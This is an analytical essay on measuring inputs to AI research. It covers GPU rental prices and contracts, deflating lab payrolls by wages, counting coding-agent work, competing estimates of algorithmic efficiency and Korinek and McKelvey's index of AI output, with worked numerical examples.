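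Contract rents for new customers also rose less than spot rents. According to Silicon Data figures reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, spot rents for the B200 were 28% higher in November 2026 than in May, while rents were 22% higher on 12-month contracts and 14% higher on 24-month contracts. If 12-month and 24-month contracts had the same hourly price in May, the 14% increase is the average of 22% for the first year and about 6% for the second. Customers who signed in November were therefore paying higher rents because of a shortage that they expected to fade.

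When a contract ends, the cloud company and the customer bargain over the next one. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the price range within which they settle. The cloud company will not accept less than it would get by leaving a powered rack idle, and the customer will not pay more than it would cost to produce the hour of computing itself. This upper limit is the customer's own user cost, as long as the customer can get chips. In a shortage, the customer cannot get them quickly, so the limit rises.

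A laboratory with a cheap contract may be able to rent out its spare hours. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported in early December 2026 that some startups were doing so. The contract rate determines how many hours the laboratory's money bought. But if it could rent out an hour instead of using it, the spot rent, after a broker's cut, is a better guide to what one more hour of experiments costs it.

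A company that uses its own chips pays neither rate. Google's cost for an hour on its TPUs, for example, is the user cost. If a forecaster knows how many chips such a company has, it is simpler to skip prices and multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran.

### A compute bill that grows 2.4x

Suppose a laboratory rents 100 million chip-hours in year one at $2.00 each, for $200 million. In year two its bill grows 2.4x, to $480 million, and the market rent for the same chip rises 35%, to $2.70. Rents on one-year H100 contracts rose by about the same percentage between October 2025 and March 2026.

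If the laboratory pays the market rent for every hour, its $480 million buys 178 million hours at $2.70 each, about 1.8 times as many as in year one. If its first contract runs for two years, the original 100 million hours still cost $200 million, and the other $280 million buys 104 million hours at $2.70. The total is then 204 million hours, or 2.0 times as many as in year one. In the second case, the average price it pays has risen 18%, about half as much as the market rent.

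A forecaster who has not looked at rents might instead use Epoch AI's estimate, based on purchase prices, that performance per dollar rises 49% a year. That gives about 3.6x (2.4 × 1.49).

| Conversion | Growth in compute | What the figure is right for |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the market rent (up 35%) | 1.8x | A laboratory that rents everything at current rates |
| Divide by the average rent paid (up 18%) | 2.0x | A laboratory whose old contract still covers half its hours |
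| Multiply by 1.49 | 3.6x | Inflation-adjusted spending on newly bought chips, if price-performance keeps to its trend |

The 3.6x figure is wrong for this laboratory, mainly because it assumes prices fell in a year when they rose. It also combines a nominal bill with an inflation-adjusted rate; using the nominal rate gives 3.5x.

The growth estimate can be right for a cloud company that pays ordinary purchase prices and spends 2.4x as much on chips as the year before, after inflation. Even then, it measures growth in the capacity added each year, not in total capacity.

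The first two figures count hours on the same kind of chip. If the laboratory moves to a faster one, the forecaster should calculate each chip's hours from its own rental price, then multiply them by the chip's speed before adding them up. Suppose the laboratory spends the whole $480 million on a chip that is 2.5 times as fast and rents for $5.40 an hour. It gets 89 million hours, equivalent to 222 million hours on the old chip, so its compute grows 2.2x. If the new chip rents for $8.70 an hour, about the same premium over the older chip as the B200 carried in late November, the same money buys the equivalent of only 138 million old-chip hours, and growth falls to 1.4x.

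For a forecast to 2030, the trend in purchase prices is a better guide than 2026 rents, because rents fall back towards the user cost as new capacity opens. The smaller rise in 24-month contract prices suggests that customers already expect some of that fall.

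## Converting payroll into research labour

An hour of research is less standardised than a chip-hour, which is a fairly standard product with a market price. Two people with the same job title can differ enormously in what they contribute and what they earn. Forecasters usually estimate a laboratory's research labour by dividing its payroll by a wage, and the choice of wage can change the estimate for a single year by a factor of two.

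### Dividing research spending by a wage

The standard method comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which became a journal article in 2020. The four economists define two quantities:

**effective researchers = research spending ÷ average pay of highly skilled workers**

**research productivity = yearly growth rate of the technology ÷ effective researchers**

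Research productivity here divides by the level of research effort, unlike the return to research, which divides by its growth rate. The pay figure is the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Spending and pay are both in nominal dollars, so dividing one by the other cancels out general inflation.

Deflating by a wage instead of a consumer price index accounts for pay rising with living standards. Imagine a country where 1,000 researchers raise living standards 2% every year, and their pay rises 2% a year after inflation. After 35 years each researcher costs twice as much in real terms. A forecaster who deflates the research budget by consumer prices would find that research input had doubled while growth had stayed the same, and would wrongly conclude that research had become half as productive. Dividing the budget by the wage gives 1,000 effective researchers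 at both the start and the end.

Bloom and colleagues show that dividing research spending by the wage also works in standard growth models where the research budget pays for equipment and materials. In those models research equipment costs the same as other goods, so its price keeps pace with general inflation, but the price of computing power does not. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on computing in each of two successive years, while the price of computing falls by a third and pay rises 10%. Its machine time rises 50%, but dividing the $1 billion by the wage shows a 9% fall in input. For an AI laboratory, it is safer to divide only the payroll by the wage.

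Another advantage of the method is that it weights people by what they earn. If a growing field has to hire less talented researchers and pays them less, each of them counts for less than one effective researcher. This works only if pay reflects ability, which is doubtful at AI laboratories.

### The result for computer chips

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of effective researchers behind this growth by adding up research spending at 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing the total by the graduate wage. The number of effective researchers rose 18-fold while the rate of improvement stayed the same, so research productivity fell 6.8% a year.

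The increase is 8-fold if each company's budget counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and 26-fold under one of the broader definitions of relevant spending.

The choice of wage series mattered less. The average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college, so pay for a graduate of fixed ability may have risen faster than the data show. Bloom and colleagues' *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) repeats the calculation with wages growing one percentage point a year faster, and again with GDP per person in place of wages. Research productivity in chips then falls 5.8% or 5.6% a year, implying an 11- or 12-fold rise in research effort.

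For chip research, deflating spending by consumer prices gives a similar result to deflating by wages. A post on the blog Nintil reworks the data for the chip manufacturer TSMC and its equipment suppliers, whose research spending rose almost 16-fold between 1995 and 2015. Dividing by wages gives an 8.1-fold rise in research effort. The post reports an 8.3-fold rise with consumer prices, but the 55.5% inflation it cites implies about 10-fold. The wage and consumer-price results are close because wages and prices changed much less than spending over those 20 years. In AI research, pay can change as fast as headcount, so the choice of deflator matters much more.

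### Is research really less productive?

The main objection to Bloom and colleagues' reading is that the economy keeps adding products. Suppose the number of researchers and the number of products both double. Each product then has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. Economy-wide figures would show twice the research for the same growth, even though research on each product is as productive as ever. Several economists made this argument in the late 1990s.

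Bloom and colleagues reply by measuring research on one product at a time, and find that research productivity falls there too. It falls for chips, and for crop yields it falls about 5% a year. They also consider the possibility that all growth comes from inventing new products, in which case economy-wide figures are the right test. US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without raising the growth rate, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

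This reply is convincing on the facts, but Nintil's post raises a different doubt. Research productivity seems to have fallen for as long as anyone has data, so perhaps nothing has gone wrong with research and it was a mistake to expect a fixed number of researchers to produce steady exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues could accept most of this. They test that expectation because many growth models assume it, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

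Neither dispute affects the count of effective researchers, which is the part AI forecasters borrow. But the argument about products also applies to AI. If a laboratory that worked only on text models moves half its researchers to video and robotics, dividing progress in text by the whole research staff will make research look half as productive as it is.

### Headcount, payroll and pay at AI laboratories

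Epoch AI estimates that the total staff of leading laboratories grew about 2–3x a year between 2023 and 2025. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. Over two years, staff would grow 4x at the bottom of this range and 9x at the top. Cunningham and colleagues base their assumption of 3x growth in research effort partly on the top of the range.

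These figures count all staff. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a private-company database that does not separate researchers and engineers from sales or operations staff. This does not affect their results if the research share of staff stays constant, but that share probably falls as a laboratory builds a business. If a company grows from 1,000 to 3,000 employees while its research staff grows from 600 to 1,200, headcount triples but research labour only doubles, so counting all staff overstates the growth of research labour.

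Whitfill and Wu could calculate average pay directly only where accounts disclosed total staff costs, as they did for DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For other years and companies, they used job adverts, visa records and salary websites to find the salary of a mid-level research scientist. They assumed that salary made up 40% of total pay, with the rest in equity and other benefits.

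The payroll and the wage it is divided by have to cover the same kinds of pay. Dividing total payroll by salary alone would not distort growth rates if salary stayed at 40% of total pay. But if salary rises from $300,000 to $330,000 while equity and other benefits rise from $450,000 to $900,000, salary grows 10% and total pay grows 64%, so salary's share falls from 40% to 27%. If total payroll quadruples over the same period, dividing by total pay gives 2.4 times as many people, while dividing by salary gives 3.6 times as many.

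Equity is also hard to value. Accountants generally record a share grant at its value on the grant date and spread that cost over the years the employee must stay to earn it. If the share price then triples, the employee receives shares worth three times the recorded amount. The grant-date value better measures what the company expected to pay for the work.

Average pay since 2024 is harder to estimate. Whitfill and Wu's series ends that year, before the bidding war of 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers are a poor guide to typical pay, but they can raise the average substantially. Twenty people earning $50 million a year would add $1 million to the average pay of a 1,000-person research staff and leave the median almost unchanged. For 2025 and 2026, total research payroll and research headcount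 are therefore much more useful than reports of individual offers.

### Better people or scarcer people

Even perfect data on pay and headcount do not show why average pay has risen. The laboratory may have hired better people, in which case it has more research labour, or good researchers may have become scarcer, in which case it is paying more for the same labour.

Suppose a laboratory employs 500 researchers at an average of $600,000 in year one, a payroll of $300 million. In year two it employs 1,000 at an average of $1.2 million, a payroll of $1.2 billion. If average pay doubled only because researchers became scarcer, labour input doubled along with headcount. If it doubled because the researchers were more able, the price of a researcher of given ability rose only as fast as graduate pay elsewhere, say 4%, and labour input grew 3.8x.

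Deflating by Bloom and colleagues' wage series implies the second interpretation. The series measures graduate pay across the whole economy, so any rise in AI researchers' pay relative to other graduates counts as extra research labour. This is reasonable for a large industry over 40 years, but much less so for a few companies competing for the same few thousand people.

The pay of people who stay at the laboratory can help separate the two explanations. Suppose the original 500 researchers now earn $1 million on average, 67% more than a year before. They are unlikely to have become 67% better at research. If the year's experience made them 5% more productive, the price of a given amount of research labour rose 59% (1.67 ÷ 1.05), and labour input grew 2.5x. The new recruits earn $1.4 million on average, so by this measure each supplies about 1.5 times as much labour as a typical researcher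 did in year one.

This method follows the same people over time, as a matched-model price index follows the same product. However, the researchers with the best outside offers may have left, so the pay of those who remain could understate the rise in the price of research labour.

The last column of the table divides a tripling of algorithmic efficiency by the growth in labour, as if labour were the only input to research.

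| Why pay doubled | Price of a given amount of research labour | Growth in labour input | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers became scarcer | Up 100% | 2.0x | 1.6 |
| Some of both | Up 59% | 2.5x | 1.2 |
| The laboratory hired better people | Up 4% | 3.8x | 0.8 |

How to interpret a rise in research pay depends on whether the forecast covers one company or the whole industry. When a laboratory hires a star researcher from a rival, its labour input rises and its rival's falls, but the industry has the same researchers as before and a larger wage bill. Industry-wide forecasts should therefore count pay rises caused by poaching mostly as higher prices.

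### GATE's shortcut

*GATE*, Epoch AI's automation model, skips the wage index and works directly from dollars to research progress. In the model, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to research spending raised to the power 0.14. This exponent is the product of two others:

**0.35 (from money to labour) × 0.4 (from labour to progress) = 0.14**

The 0.35 means that a 1% increase in research spending buys only about 0.35% more labour, because the extra demand pushes up pay. The 0.4 means that a 1% increase in labour speeds up progress by only about 0.4%, partly because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. It comes from Erdil and colleagues' estimate for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of its development. Epoch AI gives no source for the 0.35. (One of the model's parameter lists shows 0.0625 as the default for software in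 place of 0.14, but this looks like a slip, since the explanation and a later calculation both use 0.14.)

Doubling the research budget therefore buys 27% more labour (2^0.35 = 1.27) and raises the growth rate of software efficiency by 10% (2^0.14 = 1.10), for example from 70% a year to 77%. The faster growth is temporary, because in *GATE* each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Without the model's ceiling on software progress, a permanently doubled budget would eventually make software about 35% more efficient than it would otherwise have been. Permanently doubling labour instead would make it about 2.4 times as efficient.

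The exponent of 0.35 fits the recent experience of individual laboratories poorly. It implies that a company would have to increase its research payroll 7-fold to double its research labour in a year, and 23-fold to triple it. Leading laboratories have doubled or tripled their staff year after year, and their payrolls are unlikely to have grown that fast. One reason for the mismatch is that *GATE* describes worldwide spending, while a single laboratory can hire from its rivals. High pay for AI researchers also attracts people from physics, mathematics and software engineering, so the supply of labour grows over several years. The 0.35 is more plausible for a sudden, industry-wide increase in spending.

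The 0.35 already allows for rising pay, so a forecaster who has divided a payroll by a wage index should use an exponent of 0.4. Using 0.14 would deduct the pay rises twice. Bloom and colleagues make no deduction for duplicated work in their main results, which amounts to an exponent of 1. They also test 0.75, which would reduce the 18-fold rise in chip research to about 9-fold.

### Counting work done by AI

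Payroll covered nearly all research labour until the six months to July 2026, when coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold, an average of about 2.2x a month. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Emberson found a similar growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* by valuing the researchers' use of coding agents at the prices outside customers pay.

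Forecasters can count the work of coding agents as compute, as hours of human work saved, or as extra researchers. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers earning $1.2 million on average and spends $3 billion a year on research compute. Over six months, the share of that compute used to run coding agents rises from 0.1% to 10%, and nothing else changes.

If AI labour is counted as compute, research input has not grown at all. The agents' share of the compute budget has risen from $3 million to $300 million a year, but total compute is the same, and experiments have lost a tenth of their machine time. The laboratory presumably moved the chips because it expected to get more research done. This method measures cost accurately but misses the gain from using the chips differently.

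**As hours of human work saved.** Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the company's research teams used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. At that rate, agents at the example laboratory, which has 1,000 researchers, put in 3,100 workdays each day. If each agent-workday replaces a quarter of a human workday, the agents save 775 human workdays. If researchers spend a fifth of their time instructing agents and checking their work, that takes 200 workdays. The laboratory then gets as much done as 1,575 researchers would without agents, so its labour input has grown about 1.6x.

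The result depends heavily on those two assumptions, and the evidence for them is thin. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by the research organisation METR in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Agents' success rates also vary a great deal between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference. Hours saved can also overstate the benefit, because researchers give agents work that they would never have done by hand.

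**As extra researchers.** Whitfill and Wu's model adds AI systems directly to the human staff:

**research labour = human researchers + (algorithmic efficiency × inference compute ÷ compute needed to run one AI researcher)**

The formula applies once an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. If every agent-workday in the example counted as a full human workday, the laboratory would have the equivalent of 4,100 researchers, and labour input would have grown about 4x.

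The laboratory's own choices suggest that this is too high. Its $300 million a year pays for about 775,000 agent-workdays (3,100 a day for 250 days), or roughly $390 each, while a human workday costs $4,800. If the two were interchangeable, the laboratory would have little reason to hire anyone, yet real laboratories have been expanding their staffs and bidding up pay. Their human researchers must be supplying something that agents do not, at least for now. This argument would be weaker if companies had not had time to adjust to agents that improve every few months. Some researchers already use agents very heavily, with Udinmwen putting the top users at up to $23,000 a day, nearly five times the daily cost of a researcher in the example.

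Adjusting for AI quality makes the count even less stable. Cunningham and colleagues suggest multiplying inference compute by a factor that grows with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. The research they draw on implies that each extra point makes a given amount of compute worth about 16–35% more AI researchers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The same chips running the newer model would therefore count as between 11 and 120 times as many researchers.

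| How the example counts AI work | Growth in research input over six months |
|---|---|
| As compute | None (total compute unchanged) |
| As hours of human work saved | Labour up about 1.6x |
| As extra researchers | Labour up about 4x |

Hours saved is the best of the three for estimating past returns to research, because it uses the same unit as the payroll and its assumptions are explicit. Counting extra researchers is unsuitable for this because the formula includes algorithmic efficiency, which is what the research produces. The formula is useful for projecting how much improvements in AI will speed up the research that produces the next generation of AI.

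Forecasters should count the chips that run the agents only once, whichever method they use. If they count the agents' work as labour, they have to subtract the $300 million from experimental compute.

OpenAI expects progress to grow more slowly than agent use. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) notes that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that people still set priorities, judge results and decide what to scale up. The value of the extra labour therefore depends partly on how easily it can replace computing power in research, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates of this lead to opposite conclusions.

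## Adjusting for more efficient algorithms

Dividing a compute bill by a rental price gives the number of calculations bought, but the same number of calculations trains a better model in 2026 than it did in 2023. Forecasters allow for this by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. Published estimates of the efficiency gain range from 1.5x to 60x a year. If a laboratory's training compute grows 5x a year, its effective compute grows 7.5x a year with an efficiency gain of 1.5x, and 50x with a gain of 10x. After three years, the two forecasts differ about 300-fold.

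### How researchers measure efficiency

The simplest method is to fix a result and track how much compute models need to reach it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of exam questions. Epoch AI calculates an efficiency gain of 2–5x a year, based on how scores rose with compute among earlier GPT models. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so a single pair of models can largely determine the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that gain repeated every month for a year, it would total 5^12, or roughly 240-million-fold.

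Other researchers estimate efficiency as a residual. They measure how much capability rose, subtract the gain they would expect from the extra compute, and attribute the rest to better software. Economists estimate productivity growth the same way. The residual also includes the effects of unmeasured inputs, such as better training data, and of errors in the compute figures.

A third option is to train models with and without an innovation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* does this on a scaled-down GPT-2 and reports compute-equivalent gains. An innovation with a gain of 2x lets a model reach the same loss (its prediction error) with half the compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that companies regularly find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. Six gains of 1.2x would multiply to about 3x if they did not overlap.

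### The competing rates

The usual figure of 3x a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In simplified form:

**loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β**

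Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Effective parameters and effective data are the actual quantities multiplied by factors that grow exponentially over time. Training compute is roughly six times parameters times data, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. For example, if better software doubles the parameter factor every 24 months and the data factor every 12 months, the compute needed for the same performance halves every 8 months.

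The paper's preferred estimate is a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x, so "3x a year" is rounded up. With updated data, the interval widens to between 1.5x and 64x a year, according to Epoch AI. The study covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, which includes teaching a model to reason through problems before it answers.

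*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a serious objection to the method. Laboratories choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, so the regression can fail to separate the effect of data from the effect of algorithms. The regression understates algorithmic progress if the best laboratories also use the most data, and overstates it if good algorithms let laboratories use less data. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the regression estimated 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

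Controlled experiments put the exponent on data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. On Whitfill's first-pass reading, their paper overstates the rate of progress ninefold in log terms, which would reduce growth from 3x a year to about 13% a year. That is probably too low, since experiments that do not share the bias find faster progress even in small models. The objection is still a good reason to doubt that the 3x estimate is accurate to one decimal place, and perhaps even to the nearest whole number.

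*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates 3.5x a year as a residual, using time horizon as the measure of capability:

**growth in efficiency = growth in time horizon ÷ slope − growth in training compute**

The slope is the percentage increase in time horizon for each 1% increase in training compute, with algorithms held fixed. The paper estimates it at about 0.454 from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same methods. Time horizons have doubled about every seven months, a growth rate of 1.19 a year in natural logs. Dividing by the slope gives 2.62, so effective compute must have grown about 14x a year. Dividing out a 3.5x annual gain in algorithmic efficiency leaves 3.9x a year for physical compute.

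The result is sensitive to the slope. With the other numbers unchanged, a slope of 0.35 would give 7.7x a year and a slope of 0.55 would give 2.2x. The paper's 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x. In principle the estimate covers both pretraining and post-training, because time horizon reflects both, but public figures on post-training compute are scarce.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 10x a year across all of training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This is a judgement based on a literature review, and Ho says it might change from day to day. One of the studies behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of model capability and test difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. The study's main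 approach gives 6x a year, and two alternatives give 10x and 20x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate of 16–60x a year for 2023 to 2025. It fits a trend to the models that had used the least compute so far to reach a given capability level. This measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The first laboratory to reach a level has often used more compute than it needed, so catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier.

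Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce efficiency gains of 10x a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2. At that rate, its methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Much of the gain probably comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

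Laboratories pay billions of dollars for data. If the efficiency estimate includes gains from better data, the research budget has to include that spending, or the return to research will look too high.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report the lowest rates in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of 2012–2023, and the innovations they tested account for a 7.9x gain. Multiplying this by published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token (2x), better datasets (3x) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6x) gives about 76x, or 1.5x a year over eleven years.

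For models as large as those of 2023, they estimate a total of 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same paper for 2.5x a year at the frontier. That rate comes from spreading a total of 22,000x, which Ho and colleagues extrapolated in 2024 from their trend, over eleven years. Ho and colleagues counted from 2014, which gives 3x a year. The difference between 2.5x and 3x is due only to the choice of starting year.

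| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pretraining, from experiments and published gains | 1.5x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, models of 2023 size | Pretraining, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1x (also cited as 2.5x) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Growth in time horizon that compute does not explain | 3.5x |
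| Ho and colleagues, 2025 study | Benchmark scores, mostly pretraining | 6x |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training, by judgement | 10x |
| MIRI | Least compute that reaches an existing level, 2023–2025 | 16–60x |

Forecasters should use a rate of algorithmic progress that matches their compute series. The 2–3x estimates suit a series of pretraining runs. The 10x figure suits total training compute, including post-training, and a budget that includes data. Applying it to pretraining compute alone would credit pretraining with gains that came from spending on post-training and data.

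### When efficiency depends on scale

Effective compute is a simple product only if an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important innovations do not. They compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. The loss above the minimum any model could reach is proportional to compute^−0.093 for transformers and compute^−0.067 for LSTMs.

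To match a transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute that grows as the transformer's compute to the power of 1.39 (0.093 ÷ 0.067). Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The fitted curves put the advantage at about 6x for a run of 10^15 FLOP and about 3,600x at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the size the paper uses for 2023. The paper's more detailed calculation for that size multiplies a 352x gain from switching to transformers, 3.7x from a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6x from everything else. On a log scale, the first two account for 88% of the total gain.

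The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation is long. The total is 3,360x, but changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction can lower it to 485x or raise it to 35,860x. The equivalent yearly factor ranges from 1.8x to 2.6x.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, a measured gain can come from buying more chips, without any new discovery. In the paper's example, laboratories keep training transformers of the same mixture-of-experts design on more and more compute. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary transformers.

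Multiplying the growth rates of compute and efficiency then gives the wrong answer when compute growth changes. Suppose physical compute has been growing 5x a year and efficiency 3x, and compute growth falls to 2x. Multiplying 2x by 3x gives 6x growth in effective compute. But if 88% of the efficiency gain came from scaling up existing designs, and that part slows in proportion to compute growth, efficiency grows only 1.7x and effective compute 3.5x. This is the extreme case, because the gains from scaling also depended on someone inventing the transformer.

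Cunningham and colleagues make the same point with an even starker model, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. Better algorithms therefore stop helping once efficiency exceeds compute. But Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the historical pattern is permanent. Laboratories expected to have more compute every year, so they had a strong incentive to look for methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different methods.

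### Prices at a fixed level of capability

Customers can see efficiency gains in what they pay to use a model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time on three tests, covering science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering. It calculates the cost of running each test by multiplying historical token prices by the number of tokens each model used. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost fell 5–10x a year for the models that offered the best price for their score, and roughly half as fast for all models together.

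Comparing the total cost of running a test is better than comparing prices per token, because newer models write much longer answers. If a new model's tokens cost a tenth as much as an older model's, but it uses five times as many, the test still costs half as much to run.

Prices fall because of better software, cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. To isolate the effect of software, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any cloud company can run, so competition should keep margins low. They divided the fall in price by the improvement in chip price-performance. For example, if prices fell 4.2x in a year and chips delivered 1.4x as much per dollar, software would account for the remaining 3x. They estimate that software improves by about 3x a year.

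This matches the 3x for pretraining, but it measures the cost of running a model rather than the compute needed to train it. A laboratory could halve its running costs by training a smaller model for longer, which would use more training compute.

The rates behind the average also vary widely. On the science test, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31x a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7x. The software engineering result is based on 21 data points. The cost of running the best available model, however, rose 3–18x a year, because the best models were larger and used more tokens on reasoning. About half of the measured progress on the science test coincided with higher spending per answer. A laboratory whose researchers always switch to the newest model may pay more each year for a day of AI help, even though help of last year's quality has become much cheaper.

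### Korinek and McKelvey's index of AI output

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, applied several of these adjustments to the whole US AI industry. They used projections of data-centre power use, along with each chip type's power rating and share of the installed stock, to calculate how many hours each type ran. They multiplied the hours by the chip's speed to get physical compute, and by its hourly rent to get spending.

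| US AI industry | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute | +145%, to $90 billion | +142%, to $219 billion |
| Physical compute | +212% | +214% |
| Implied price of compute | −21% | −23% |
| Training output, adjusted for efficiency | +782% | +788% |
| Inference output, adjusted for quality | +3,798% | +3,754% |
| All AI output, adjusted for quality | +2,290% | +2,271% |

Averaged over the two years, spending grew about 144% a year and physical compute about 213%. The implied price of compute in the third row is calculated from the first two. In 2024, spending multiplied by 2.45 and compute by 3.12, so the price multiplied by 2.45 ÷ 3.12 = 0.79, a fall of 21%. In 2025 the ratio was 0.77, a fall of 23%.

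This fall comes entirely from the switch to newer chips, because Korinek and McKelvey used one rental price for each type of chip in all three years, the lowest contract rate they could find. H100 rents fell 23% between September 2024 and June 2025, so the true price of compute probably fell faster, and spending probably grew more slowly, than the table shows. The method would err in the opposite direction for 2026, when rents rose.

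The efficiency adjustment depends on how much compute went to training and research and how much to inference. Nobody publishes the split, so they assumed half each. For training, they multiplied growth in physical compute by the pretraining trend of Ho and colleagues, in which the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, a gain of 2.83x a year. Physical compute grew 3.12x in 2024, so effective training compute grew 3.12 × 2.83, or 8.8x, an increase of 782%.

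For inference, they built a price index from data that Demirer and colleagues collected on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. They grouped models into tiers by test performance and tracked the lowest price per token in each tier every month. A new top tier joins the index only in the month after it appears, so its launch does not move the index. Prices per token fell by a factor of 35 a year. But answers to test questions also got about 2.2x longer each year, so the price of an answer fell by a factor of about 16 (35 ÷ 2.2), or 94%, a year. Combined with spending growth of 2.45x, this gives about 39x as much inference output in 2024.

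They applied the inference index to spending because it already reflects cheaper chips, and the training rate to physical compute because it covers only software. Applying the inference index to physical compute would count the improvement in chips twice, giving 50x instead of 39x.

Weighting the two outputs by their equal shares of spending gives a total of (39.0 + 8.8) ÷ 2 = 23.9x. Averaging log growth rates instead, as the identity for research effort does, would give 18.5x. Because the components grow at such different speeds, the choice of averaging formula alone changes total growth from about 2,290% to 1,750%.

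The inference index matters even more. Its 16x fall is faster than the 5–10x a year that Gundlach and colleagues found when they priced whole tests. With their range instead of 16x, total output in 2024 would have grown by about 950% to 1,570%, which is still very large but well below 2,000%.

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge several limitations. Their index assumes that profit margins on inference stayed about the same. If margins fell from 60% to 40% over a year, prices would drop by a third with no gain in efficiency, and the true improvement would be closer to 11x than 16x. Counting compute in FLOP also misses improvements in memory and in the connections between chips. Their largest caveat is that test scores may be a poor guide to economic value.

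Korinek and McKelvey's figures for "AI GDP" become odd when valued at old prices. This measure adds training to the revenue from AI services, then subtracts electricity and labour. In ordinary dollars it was $251 billion in 2025. At 2023 prices it was $31 trillion, about as much as the output of the whole US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. They calculate that even if all the quality gains had passed straight into final goods, US growth would have been at most two percentage points higher in 2024 and four in 2025.

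### Counting the same progress twice

Korinek and McKelvey set out to measure output, so efficiency belongs in their index. Using their training series to measure research input would be a mistake, because algorithmic efficiency is an output of the research.

For illustration, we can treat all of the training and research compute in their 2024 estimate as the input to research. Physical compute grew 3.12x and efficiency 2.83x, so the return to research is ln 2.83 ÷ ln 3.12, or 0.91. With effective compute as the input, growth is 8.8x and the return falls to ln 2.83 ÷ ln 8.8, or 0.48. A forecaster who divides the budget by the price of *effective* compute, which fell 72% in 2024 on these figures, gets the same lower return.

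If r is the correct return, the double-counted one is:

**r ÷ (1 + r)**

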